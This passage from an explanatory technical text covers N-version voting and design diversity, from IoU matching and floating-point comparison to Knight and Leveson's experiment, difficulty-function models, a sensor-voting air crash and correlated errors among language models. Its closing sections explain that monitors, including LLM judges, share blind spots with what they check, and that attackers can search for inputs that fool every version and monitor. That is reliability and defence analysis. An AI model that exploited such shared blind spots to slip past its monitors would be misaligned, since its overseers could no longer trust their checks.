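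But wrong answers are seldom equally likely. McAllister and colleagues point out that a conspicuous fault can cause most of the errors to fall on one answer, so that a task with many possible answers behaves as if it had few. In the multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

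### Matching boxes and numbers

Two detectors almost never draw exactly the same box round a pedestrian, so the voter needs a rule for deciding when two boxes match. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2024) require the same label and an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.8. IoU, also used in the runway test, is the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If no two detectors match, the voter gives no output and the car does not update its speed or acceleration.

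An IoU threshold of 0.8 is strict for a pedestrian. With the camera from the earlier examples, a person 20 m away might fill a box 30 pixels wide and 85 tall. If the second detector draws the same box 3 pixels to the right, the IoU is 27/33, or 0.82, and the boxes match. A shift of 4 pixels lowers the IoU to 26/34, or 0.76, which is too low for a match. Four pixels at that distance is only 8 cm, too little to affect a decision to brake, but the voter would treat the detectors as disagreeing about whether anyone is there. A looser threshold avoids this but may merge the boxes of two people when one is walking partly behind the other.

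Approximate matching also complicates majority voting. If three boxes are each shifted 3 pixels from the last, the middle one matches both others, but the outer two have an IoU of only 0.67 and do not match each other. The voter needs a rule for whether this counts as agreement among all three and which box to pass on. It also has to vote on each object separately, or a disagreement about a distant cyclist would block an agreement about a nearby pedestrian. If a detector reports no box near a location, that counts as a vote that nobody is there.

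When the versions label every pixel, the voter can take the majority label at each pixel. *Identification of Spurious Labels in Machine Learning Data Sets* (2020) combines several networks' maps of the drivable area in this way, then counts the pixels that differ from the human label to find labeling mistakes. If this method were used for driving, the majority map could differ from every network's map. For example, if one network marks the whole width of a road as drivable, another only the left third and another only the right third, the majority map has a gap in the middle.

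The median is the usual way to combine single numbers. Suppose three versions estimate the distance to the pedestrian as 23.1 m, 23.4 m and 200 m, because the third has missed her. The mean is 82 m, but the median is 23.4 m. If two of the three values are correct, the median always lies between them or equals one of them, however wrong the third is. The median fails when two versions are wrong in the same direction, as with 23.1 m, 200 m and 200 m, where it is 200 m.

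Taking the median gives a result even when the versions disagree. Estimates of 10, 40 and 200 m have a median of 40 m, although neither of the other estimates is close to it. A designer can have the voter pass on the median only if another estimate is within, say, 1 m of it, and report disagreement otherwise.

### Correct versions that disagree

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, describe how a vote can fail even when every version is correct. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so two correct methods can give slightly different results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 gives a number slightly above 0.3, while 3 divided by 10 gives the same number as 0.3. If each version then checks whether its result exceeds 0.3, the comparison is true in one and false in the other, and the two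 may follow different branches from there. Brilliant and colleagues show that consistent results for such comparisons cannot be guaranteed.

Suppose two versions in the car must agree on whether to brake, and each compares its own distance estimate with the switching distance of 23.25 m. One estimates 23.24 m and outputs "brake", while the other estimates 23.26 m and outputs "hold speed". Both estimates are accurate to about a centimetre, but the voter receives opposite decisions. A tolerance would let the voter treat the two distances as agreeing, but it doesn't help when the voter compares only the decisions.

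One remedy is to vote before the comparison. The versions exchange their distances, the voter picks one, and every version compares that number with 23.25 m. This works only if all the versions calculate a distance at the same stage, which limits how differently they can be designed. Neural networks have a similar problem at their last step. A detector usually lists an object only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, two detectors with confidences of 0.49 and 0.51 in the same pedestrian give opposite answers.

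Plans are harder to combine because a task can have several good answers that are very different from each other. In *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications*, Pullum calls this general problem "multiple correct results" and considers the lack of a way to handle it one factor that limits N-version programming in practice.

Suppose a fallen branch lies in the middle of a wide road. One planner steers 2 m to the left of it and another steers 2 m to the right. Either plan is safe, but their average leads straight into the branch. A median can fail in the same way. Suppose a third planner stays in the middle and brakes to a halt. A voter that takes the median of each quantity separately combines the third planner's steering (straight ahead) with the other two planners' speed (15 m/s), so the car hits the branch at full speed even though all three plans were safe.

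The voter should therefore choose one complete plan. It can first vote on the type of manoeuvre (left, right or stop) and then pick a plan of the winning type. If all three differ, there is no majority, but the system can test each plan against an explicit safety rule, such as the switching condition, and follow any plan that passes. The system also has to keep to its choice, because a car that picks the left-hand plan in one cycle and the right-hand plan in the next may steer back and forth until it reaches the branch.

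### The voter as a single point of failure

Every answer passes through the voter, so a fault there can produce a wrong answer even when all three versions are correct. If the voter fails 0.1% of the time and the three versions are each independently wrong 1% of the time, the system is wrong about 0.13% of the time, and the voter causes more than three-quarters of those failures. *N Version Programming* (2009), which describes the technique as a design pattern, warns against running the voter on a processor that also runs a version, because the voting stops if that processor does.

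Keeping the voter simple helps, but Parhami, a computer engineer at the University of California, Santa Barbara, notes that the circuitry of hardware voters grows faster than the number of inputs and that faults in it tend to be critical. He proposes designs based on the Boyer–Moore algorithm, whose circuitry grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. In its usual form, the algorithm reads the outputs one by one and keeps a candidate and a counter. When the counter is at zero, the next output becomes the candidate. An output that matches the candidate adds one to the counter, and a different output subtracts one. If one output has a majority, it is the candidate at the end. The final candidate may also lack a majority, as C does when the outputs are A, B and C, so the voter still has to count the candidate's votes before passing it on.

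This algorithm only works if outputs can be compared for exact equality. A voter for bounding boxes or plans instead needs tolerances, matching rules and a policy for ties, and a mistake in any of these is a systematic fault. Running three copies of the voter protects against a broken chip, but all three would share a mistake such as an IoU threshold that is too strict.

### Periodic reloading in a simulated car

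*Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) combines voting with "rejuvenation", which means reloading a network from protected memory. It addresses networks that work at first but later degrade because radiation flips bits in memory or an attacker alters the weights (the numbers a network learns in training). A vote can mask one such network, but if it isn't repaired, a second may fail too, leaving the healthy networks without a majority.

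In one mathematical model, each version is healthy, compromised or stopped. A compromised version still answers but is wrong more often. A healthy version takes 1,523 seconds on average to become compromised, and a compromised one takes another 1,523 seconds on average to stop. The system can detect a stopped version and reloads it in half a second. It cannot tell a compromised version from a healthy one, so it also reloads a randomly chosen version every 300 seconds. With three working versions, the voter accepts the answer that at least two of them give. With two, it skips the output unless they agree, and with one, it accepts that version's output.

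Wen and colleagues took the error rates from three networks that classify German traffic signs. The healthy networks were wrong on 6.3% of 12,630 test images on average, and on 24.0% after the researchers had changed some of their weights at random. The model then gave these reliabilities:

| System | Without periodic reloading | With periodic reloading |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 0.848 | 0.920 |
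| Two versions | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three versions | 0.903 | 0.953 |

Periodic reloading helped in every case. Two versions did better than three because the model counts a skipped output as correct. In this model, one of two healthy versions would be right and the other wrong on roughly 8% of signs, and the voter would skip nearly all of those. If skipping counted as a failure, two healthy versions would have a reliability of about 0.90, below the 0.937 of one healthy version. Whether a skip is harmless depends on what the car does next and how many skips occur in a row.

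The figures for three versions also seem too high. If skips count as correct, adding a third version cannot raise the reliability, because a two-of-three vote is wrong whenever the first two versions are wrong together. Yet the model gives 0.989 for three healthy versions and 0.977 for two. It also gives a higher reliability for three compromised versions (0.927) than for two compromised versions and a healthy one (0.816). The likely cause is an extra factor of *p* in the formula for three versions in the same condition, which is missing from the general formula quoted earlier in the study. Without that factor, the reliability of three healthy versions is 0.947. The reliability of three versions without periodic reloading falls from 0.903 to about 0.861, only slightly above the 0.848 for one version.

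Wen and colleagues also tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator. Three sizes of the detector YOLOv5 voted on what was in front of the car. A version became compromised after 8 seconds on average, and periodic reloading, when used, restarted one version every 3 seconds. The car drove eight routes on four maps, five times each with reloading and five times without, in runs of about 30 seconds. It collided in 33 of the 40 runs without reloading and in none of the runs with it.

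On one route, the researchers varied the interval between reloads. With reloads every 3 seconds, the car collided in none of five runs. It collided in one of five at 5 seconds, two at 7 seconds and three at 9 seconds. Five runs per setting is a small sample, but the trend is what we would expect if compromised versions accumulate between reloads.

The difference between 33 collisions and none is too large to be due to chance. But both groups of runs used three versions and a vote, so the experiment measures the benefit of reloading, not of voting. Faults also arrived about 190 times as often as in the mathematical model, which makes any repair mechanism look valuable. The 40 runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 7% per half-minute run.

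The study assumes that the voter and the reloading mechanism never fail. In the simulator, reloading took up half a second of every three seconds, so one of the three detectors was absent about a sixth of the time. More importantly, reloading only restores the network to its state after training. It will repair a detector that misses a woman in a padded coat because of a flipped bit, but not one that misses her because the training images contained no winter coats.

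### Many samples from one language model

Unlike a typical detector, a language model can generate words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. A developer can therefore take a vote among several answers from a single model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used such votes in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one mistake per thousand moves would have almost no chance of finishing without an error.

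The system treated each move as a separate question. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The system sampled answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. With *k* = 3, sampling stops after three answers if they are all identical. If the first two differ, at least three more are needed.

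Let *p* now be the probability that a single sample is right, and suppose that there is only one possible wrong answer. A vote that the right answer wins contains some number *m* of wrong samples and *m* + *k* right ones, so any particular order of those samples has probability *p*^(*m*+*k*)(1 − *p*)^*m*. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a vote that the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*^*m*(1 − *p*)^(*m*+*k*). The first is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second, whatever *m* is. The odds of a correct result are therefore (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* to one, and its probability is

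P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If each sample is right 99% of the time and the required lead is *k* = 3, the vote is wrong about once in a million steps, and the chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error is only about one in three. Raising *k* to 4 increases that chance to about 99%. If each sample is right 99.9% of the time, *k* = 3 is enough for a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

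Meyerson and colleagues ran the puzzle with GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and *k* = 3. The system discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, on the theory that such answers probably came from faulty reasoning. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The formula assumes that samples err independently and with the same probability at every step. But if a prompt confuses the model, all its samples are likely to be wrong, even when no sample influences another. At a step where each sample is right 40% of the time, a vote with *k* = 3 and a single wrong alternative is right 23% of the time, and a larger *k* makes the result worse. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters in a majority vote grows, the error rate approaches the share of cases in which one voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

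In a preliminary check, two runs over the same 10,000 steps shared no errors. At an error rate of around one in a thousand, each run would have contained only about ten errors, so the check could easily have missed a few unusually difficult steps. The full run of a million steps did contain such steps. If errors had been independent, the first two samples would both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps, but this happened considerably more often, especially when the software tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them.

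One step took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some samples reversed one of these lists. They treated disk 14, the largest on that peg, as the top disk and proposed putting disk 13 on it, although disk 2 was on top. The wrong samples made the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the voter counted them as two answers. If they had all written it the same way, their votes would have been counted together against the right answer. A few lines of ordinary code that checked whether each move was legal would have rejected both wrong answers.

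On other tasks, repeated sampling may add almost nothing. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models predicted how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of the people, and five runs were no more accurate than one for the worst-served group. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of two samples from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91 across questions, and 30 samples were equivalent to about 1.08 independent ones.

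## Why different versions fail on the same inputs

Separately built versions should do better than repeated samples from one model, but how much better depends on whether they fail independently. Two versions fail independently if knowing that one fails on an input doesn't change the probability that the other does. If three versions are each wrong on 1% of inputs, a majority vote is wrong about once in 3,400 inputs when they fail independently and once in 100 when they always fail together.

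### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Researchers had found common faults in separately written programs by the early 1980s, but none of their experiments could show whether failures were statistically independent. Knight and Leveson designed theirs for that purpose. They gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students wrote in Pascal and had instructions not to discuss the work with one another. The experiment then went as follows:

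1. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct results, for debugging.
2. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.
3. The researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs.
4. They compared the 241 values that each program calculated per input with those of a "gold" program, which had already gone through several million tests. Any difference counted as a failure.

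Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs, just under 1%. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, which is 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs failed on the same inputs far more often than others. One Irvine program failed on 97 inputs, and a Virginia program that failed on just 0.23% of inputs overall failed on 94 of those 97. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any Virginia program.

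About half of the 45 faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the program's limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. The students had not copied from each other, and Knight and Leveson did not find the cause in the specification. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips and leaves common misconceptions.

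Voting still helped. In a later paper they give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for a group of three, an improvement by a factor of about 18. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600. They concluded that the assumption of independence fails for this problem, so calculations that rely on it will overestimate reliability. They did not claim that N-version programming is useless, and they left open whether the result extends to other programs.

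### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, so this account of the dispute comes from one of the parties.

Avizienis blamed the students' "casual programming process" and argued that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in any experiment for which his group had published failure rates. In one of those experiments, single programs failed on 27% of inputs and groups of three on 20%. Knight and Leveson conceded that the comparison may be unfair because his group may have picked difficult inputs.

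He also objected that the task was small, with a six-page specification compared with 64 pages in his own six-language experiment. Knight and Leveson replied that both tasks were tiny by industrial standards, and that the longer specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results. That would work against diversity by leaving programmers less room to differ.

Counting identical faults cannot show that versions fail independently, because a voter compares outputs, and different faults can cause failures on the same input. In the six-language experiment, which was said to contradict Knight and Leveson's, researchers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them. But many of the coincident failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment at Virginia and Irvine came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Knight and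 Leveson found no sign that the six-language group had tested whether failures were independent.

Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, argued that a vote fails only if the majority gives similar wrong answers, and objected that Knight and Leveson had counted any input on which most versions failed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has not done its job. That is right for an aircraft's flight controls, but Joseph's objection is stronger for a system with a fallback. A car on a quiet street would brake if three versions gave different wrong answers, so the vote would fail only if the wrong answers matched.

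An experiment led by David Eckhardt of NASA, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, settled the factual question. Four universities produced 20 programs with a method close to the one Avizienis recommended, and one of his former students took part. Single programs failed on 0.6% of inputs and groups of three on 0.02%. Voting helped again, but the failures were again not independent. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) treat the independence assumption as untenable but accept clear evidence that diversity brings some gain. Engineers therefore have to measure the dependence in each system, which they call hard.

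### Some inputs are harder than others

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programmers working independently can write programs that fail on the same inputs. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all the versions programmers might write that fail on *x*. This measures how hard the input is. For pedestrian detectors trained on the usual data, *θ* might be low for a man in a T-shirt and high for a woman in a padded coat.

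Now pick two versions at random, independently of each other. On a fixed input *x*, each fails with probability *θ*(*x*), and both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that the system receives in use gives

P(one version fails) = E[*θ*]

P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = E[*θ*]² + Var(*θ*)

The last step uses the definition of variance. If the two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be E[*θ*]², so they fail together more often than that unless *θ* is the same for every input. This happens even if the programmers have no contact, because a failure of one version is evidence that the input is hard, which makes a failure of the other more likely.

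Rare failures therefore don't show that versions fail independently. If *θ* is zero for almost every input and 0.1 for a few, the versions rarely fail, but their failures are dependent because they all fall on the same few inputs. Failures would be independent if *θ* were 0.3 for every input, even though the versions would be unreliable.

Suppose that *θ* is 0.01 on 95% of images and 0.6 on the remaining 5%, which show people in winter clothes. A single detector is wrong on 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 3.95% of images. The error rate of a majority vote among three detectors is the average of 3*θ*² − 2*θ*³ over all images. The table gives the error rates for larger groups, calculated in the same way.

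| Versions | Wrong on ordinary images | Wrong on winter images | Wrong overall | Prediction from independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% | 3.95% | 3.95% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 64.8% | 3.27% | 0.46% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 68.3% | 3.41% | 0.06% |
| 17 | almost never | 80.1% | 4.01% | below 0.000001% |

Voting nearly eliminates the errors on ordinary images but adds errors on the winter ones, where most detectors are wrong. The error rate here is lowest with three versions. With seventeen it is higher than with one, and as more versions are added it approaches 5%, the share of winter images.

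Eckhardt and Lee prove that a majority vote is on average at least as reliable as a single version if *θ*, the proportion of versions that fail on a given input, never exceeds one half. Even then, assuming that versions fail independently can greatly overstate the benefit of voting. In one of their hypothetical examples, no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail, and a single version fails on two in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but in their model it takes 17.

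The model describes the average over all the versions that could have been written. A particular pair can do better, and may even fail on separate inputs. One program from Irvine and one from Virginia, for example, never failed together. A designer who has two finished detectors should therefore measure how often they fail together rather than infer it from the theory. This is impossible in practice for extremely rare failures, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence in such cases.

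### Methods that find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all versions come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Suppose that one team has to use method A and another method B, each with its own difficulty function. By the same argument as before,

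P(both fail) = E[*θ_A θ_B*] = E[*θ_A*] E[*θ_B*] + Cov(*θ_A*, *θ_B*)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion from a model of redundant hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, which shows that deliberately different methods can, in theory, do better than independence.

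Suppose instead that the two detectors come from different methods, and that method A often fails on people in winter clothes and method B on people partly hidden behind parked cars. Each has *θ* = 0.6 on its own 5% of images and 0.01 elsewhere, and the two sets of images do not overlap. Each detector alone is still wrong on 3.95% of images. They are both wrong on the same image in 0.07% of cases, compared with 0.16% under independence and 1.81% for two detectors that often fail on the same images. With a third method that often fails on yet another 5%, a two-of-three vote is wrong on about 0.2% of images, compared with 3.27% for three versions of one method.

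Using different versions helps only to the extent that different inputs are hard for each. Two teams don't achieve this by using different programming languages if they train on the same summer photographs. Later work can also undo the difference between versions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Detectors could also become more alike if every team retrains on the same collection of past failures.

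### One number for dependence

Engineers often want to summarise dependence in a single number. Wen and colleagues, whose simulated car voted among three detectors, quote a formula with a dependence factor *α*, the share of one version's failures that another version has as well. If each version fails with probability *p*, any two fail together with probability *αp*. The formula then assumes that the remaining version fails on a share *α* of those inputs too, so all three fail with probability *α*²*p*. That leaves *αp*(1 − *α*) for each of the three ways in which exactly two can fail, and the vote fails with probability

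*F* = 3*αp*(1 − *α*) + *α*²*p*

Independence corresponds to *α* = *p*, not *α* = 0, and reduces the formula to the familiar 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. At *α* = 1 the versions are copies and *F* equals *p*. The vote also breaks even with a single version at *α* = ½, and it is worse than a single version when *α* is between ½ and 1.

The assumption about the third version is questionable. In the example with winter clothes, *α* = 0.46 gives *F* = 3.77%, but the correct figure is 3.27%. Once two detectors have failed, the image almost certainly shows winter clothes, so the third fails 60% of the time rather than 46%. More of the failures are therefore unanimous, and fewer inputs are affected in total. Eckhardt and Lee already doubted in 1985 that a single coefficient could capture a dependence that varies from input to input.

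Wen and colleagues measured *α* on three networks that classify German traffic signs. For each pair, they divided the number of images that both got wrong by the larger of the two error counts, and then averaged over the pairs. This gave *α* = 0.444, and the networks' average error rate was *p* = 0.063. With these values, the formula gives the vote a failure probability of 5.9%, only slightly better than the 6.3% of an average single network. If the networks failed independently, it would be 1.1%.

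Yet their table gives a reliability of 98.86% for three healthy networks, which coincidentally is almost exactly the value for independence. They introduce the table as an evaluation on the test images, but its values do not seem to come from counting votes. All nine follow from their reliability functions if *α* is about 0.370, which is not the value they report. The function for three healthy networks also contains the extra factor of *p* mentioned earlier.

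The study's other measurements rule out 98.86% as the vote's real accuracy. If the three overlaps average 0.444, at least one pair of networks has an overlap of 0.444 or more. In every pair, the less accurate network is wrong on at least 7.0% of images, so the pair with that overlap is wrong together on at least 3.1%, and the vote can be right on at most 96.9%. AlexNet, the best single network, was right on 96.0%, so voting may have improved on it by less than one percentage point, or done worse. Counting the images on which two or more networks were wrong would settle this without a formula.

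### Which differences separate the errors

In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (2019), Machida measured how often different models make the same mistakes. In his main test, a small convolutional network, the type usually used for images, got 109 of 10,000 images of handwritten digits wrong. He compared it with two other learning algorithms, two other network designs, and the same network on altered images. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

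| Compared with the network | Own errors | Of the 109 errors, shared | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 293 | 82 (75%) | 3 |
| Support vector machine | 296 | 73 (67%) | 3 |
| Network without convolutions | 155 | 56 (51%) | 2 |
| Deeper convolutional network | 89 | 46 (42%) | 1 |
| Same network, digits shifted by 2 pixels | 393 | 70 (64%) | 4 |
| Same network, digits rotated by 20° | 691 | 76 (70%) | 8 |
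| Same network, noise added | 128 | 93 (85%) | 1 |

None of the alternatives makes errors that are close to independent of the network's. Surprisingly, a random forest shares more of the network's errors than another network does, even though it works quite differently. Part of the reason is that the random forest makes more errors overall. The 82 shared errors are 75% of the network's errors but only 28% of the random forest's, so overlap figures from different studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

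A majority vote among the network, the random forest and the support vector machine would be wrong on 193 images, compared with 109 for the network alone. If the three models' errors were independent, the vote would be wrong on about 15. The vote corrects the network on 20 images where both other models are right, but it adds errors on 104 images where the network is right and both others are wrong. A vote beats its best member only if it corrects more of that member's errors than it adds. A vote among the three network designs corrects 26 errors and adds 27, so it makes 90 errors against 89 for the best network.

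On a smaller set of Belgian traffic signs, the random forest also misclassified 114 of the 130 signs that the convolutional network misclassified. The network without convolutions made almost twice as many errors overall as the convolutional network, but it made none on the 45 stop signs, where the convolutional network made three. A version that is less accurate overall can therefore be worth including if it does better on the most important inputs, although 45 signs are too few to rely on.

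Machida's networks were small and his images simple, so his results are preliminary, but a later measurement by Wen and colleagues supports them. By their measure, the average overlap is 36% for Machida's three networks on digits and 44% for the three better-known designs they trained on traffic signs. In both studies, all the models learned from the same training images and so shared any gaps in them.

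Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2022), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared image classifiers that differed in settings, design, training method and dataset, and found that the more two models' training differed, the less their errors correlated. Combining two models that were each right on about 76.5% of ImageNet photographs raised accuracy to 83.4%. For the pedestrian detectors, this suggests spending money on winter photographs from another country before spending it on another network design.

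Versions can also receive different inputs. The Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System* compares two models on one camera image, one model on images from two cameras, and two models with a camera each. The best arrangement depends on where the errors come from. A second camera at another angle helps if a reflection hides a pedestrian from the first, but not if neither model has learned to recognise her coat. A lidar takes a different kind of measurement, so glare that dazzles a camera may not affect it, though heavy fog can impair both.

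A designer can go further and give the versions different tasks. One network might detect pedestrians while another marks the road surface that is free to drive on. The second network does not have to recognize pedestrians, and a padded coat should be as easy to tell apart from asphalt as a T-shirt is. The outputs are harder to compare, however, because a bollard interrupts the free surface just as a person does. Both networks may also fail on a dark coat against a dark road.

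### Two frozen sensors

Voting among identical sensors has contributed to a fatal accident. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 of XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan in France as flight 888T. The crew was checking the leased aircraft's systems before the airline returned it to Air New Zealand. The A320 has three sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The flight computers normally prevent a pilot from pulling the nose up that far.

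According to the French accident investigators, workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without protecting the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during the flight. Both stuck at nearly the same angle, which was normal for cruising. The third still moved freely, but the computers rejected its readings because they differed from the other two, which agreed.

The crew then tested the stall protection at low altitude by letting the aircraft slow down, expecting the computers to intervene. The computers did not, because the two frozen sensors still indicated a harmless angle. The aircraft stalled, the crew lost control, and it crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board. The investigators also criticised the improvised test, which left little height for a recovery.

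The voter followed the two readings that agreed, as its designers intended, and the same rule would have removed a faulty sensor if only one had frozen. The rule relies on faulty sensors disagreeing with each other. Here, water made two of them fail in the same way, and it might have done the same to a fourth sensor of that type. A check that did not depend on these sensors might have flagged a constant angle as physically implausible for an aircraft slowing down in level flight.

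### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models from competing companies can make the same mistakes, even though they look like independently built versions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, models that chose at random among the wrong ones would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both their companies and designs differed. This complicates the design of voting systems, since the obvious choice is to combine the best models available.

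Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. In simplified form, with *c* for the observed agreement and *e* for the expected agreement, their measure is

*κ* = (*c* − *e*)/(1 − *e*)

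Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 81.3% of questions, nearly always because both were right. If they actually agree on 90%, *κ* is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full version of *κ* uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, so it also captures similarity between models that divide their probability among the same answers.

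With this measure, Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Better models make fewer mistakes, but another model is less likely to detect the ones that remain.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that cost was always a major obstacle, because *N* independent programs cost about *N* times as much as one, and that language models have now made programs cheap enough for people to experiment with many versions of one specification. These versions are not necessarily independent, however. Models trained on the same public code may have learned the same mistaken shortcut for comparing angles, and programs from a single model have even more in common than those written by Knight and Leveson's students at two universities.

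The 1986 procedure would test this directly. It would involve generating the programs, running them all on the same random inputs, and comparing the number of joint failures with the number expected if the programs failed independently. Two independent programs that each fail on 0.1% of inputs should fail together about once in a million tests, so fifty joint failures in a million tests would be conclusive evidence against independence. Programs that are identical apart from variable names should count as one, because copies always fail together.

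### A monitor with the same blind spots

A learned monitor is in the same position as another version. Let *θ*(*x*) again be the probability that the detector is wrong on image *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the monitor would overlook an error on that image. An undetected error requires both, so by Littlewood and Miller's argument

P(undetected error) = E[*θm*] = E[*θ*] E[*m*] + Cov(*θ*, *m*)

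Suppose the monitor would overlook 10% of errors on ordinary images but 80% on images of winter clothes, because its training photographs were also taken in summer. Averaged over all images, *m* is 13.5%. A designer who multiplied this by the detector's error rate of 3.95% would expect undetected errors on 0.53% of images. The correct figure is 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 2.5%, which is almost five times as high. The monitor's coverage is 37%, not the 86.5% the designer expected.

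Engineers can easily make this mistake if they test the monitor on artificial errors, for example by deleting boxes from the detector's output on ordinary images. These errors are spread over all images, while the detector's real errors are concentrated in the hard ones, so coverage has to be measured on the real errors.

Under heavy noise, the runway detector was wrong on most images, and the monitor of Dario and colleagues missed nearly all of its errors. The second network in the monitor of Zimmermann and colleagues helped on ordinary photographs but much less in rain, snow and fog, where the scene was hard to see.

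The same problem arises when one language model judges another's answers. If both models share a misconception, the judge will approve the wrong answers that result from it. An attacker can also deliberately search for such shared weaknesses.

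## Voting against corrupted data and attacks

An accidental fault causes a failure only when the wrong input happens to come along, but an attacker can choose the input. In the earlier example, two detectors built by different methods were both wrong on only 0.07% of the images a car meets in ordinary traffic. An attacker who can influence what the camera sees needs only one image on which both detectors fail, and can reuse it. In the notation of the last section, the designer has measured the average of *θ_A θ_B*, while the attacker looks for its maximum, which may be close to 1 even when the average is very small. The image may also be one that ordinary traffic would never produce, so road testing would not have included it.

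Building the versions differently helps less than one might hope, because an input made to fool one model often fools others that do the same task, even if their designs differ. An attacker may therefore be able to fool all of the car's detectors at once without a copy of them.

Monitors have a similar weakness, since many detectors of unusual inputs work well on test images but fail against an attacker who knows how they work. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) describes a "cat and mouse" game in which stronger attacks quickly break new defences. Methods for cleaning training data also often rely on rules of thumb that fail once attackers adapt, according to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers therefore look for a voting scheme with a proof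 that covers every attack of a stated kind, including ones not yet invented.

### Seven networks trained on faulty data

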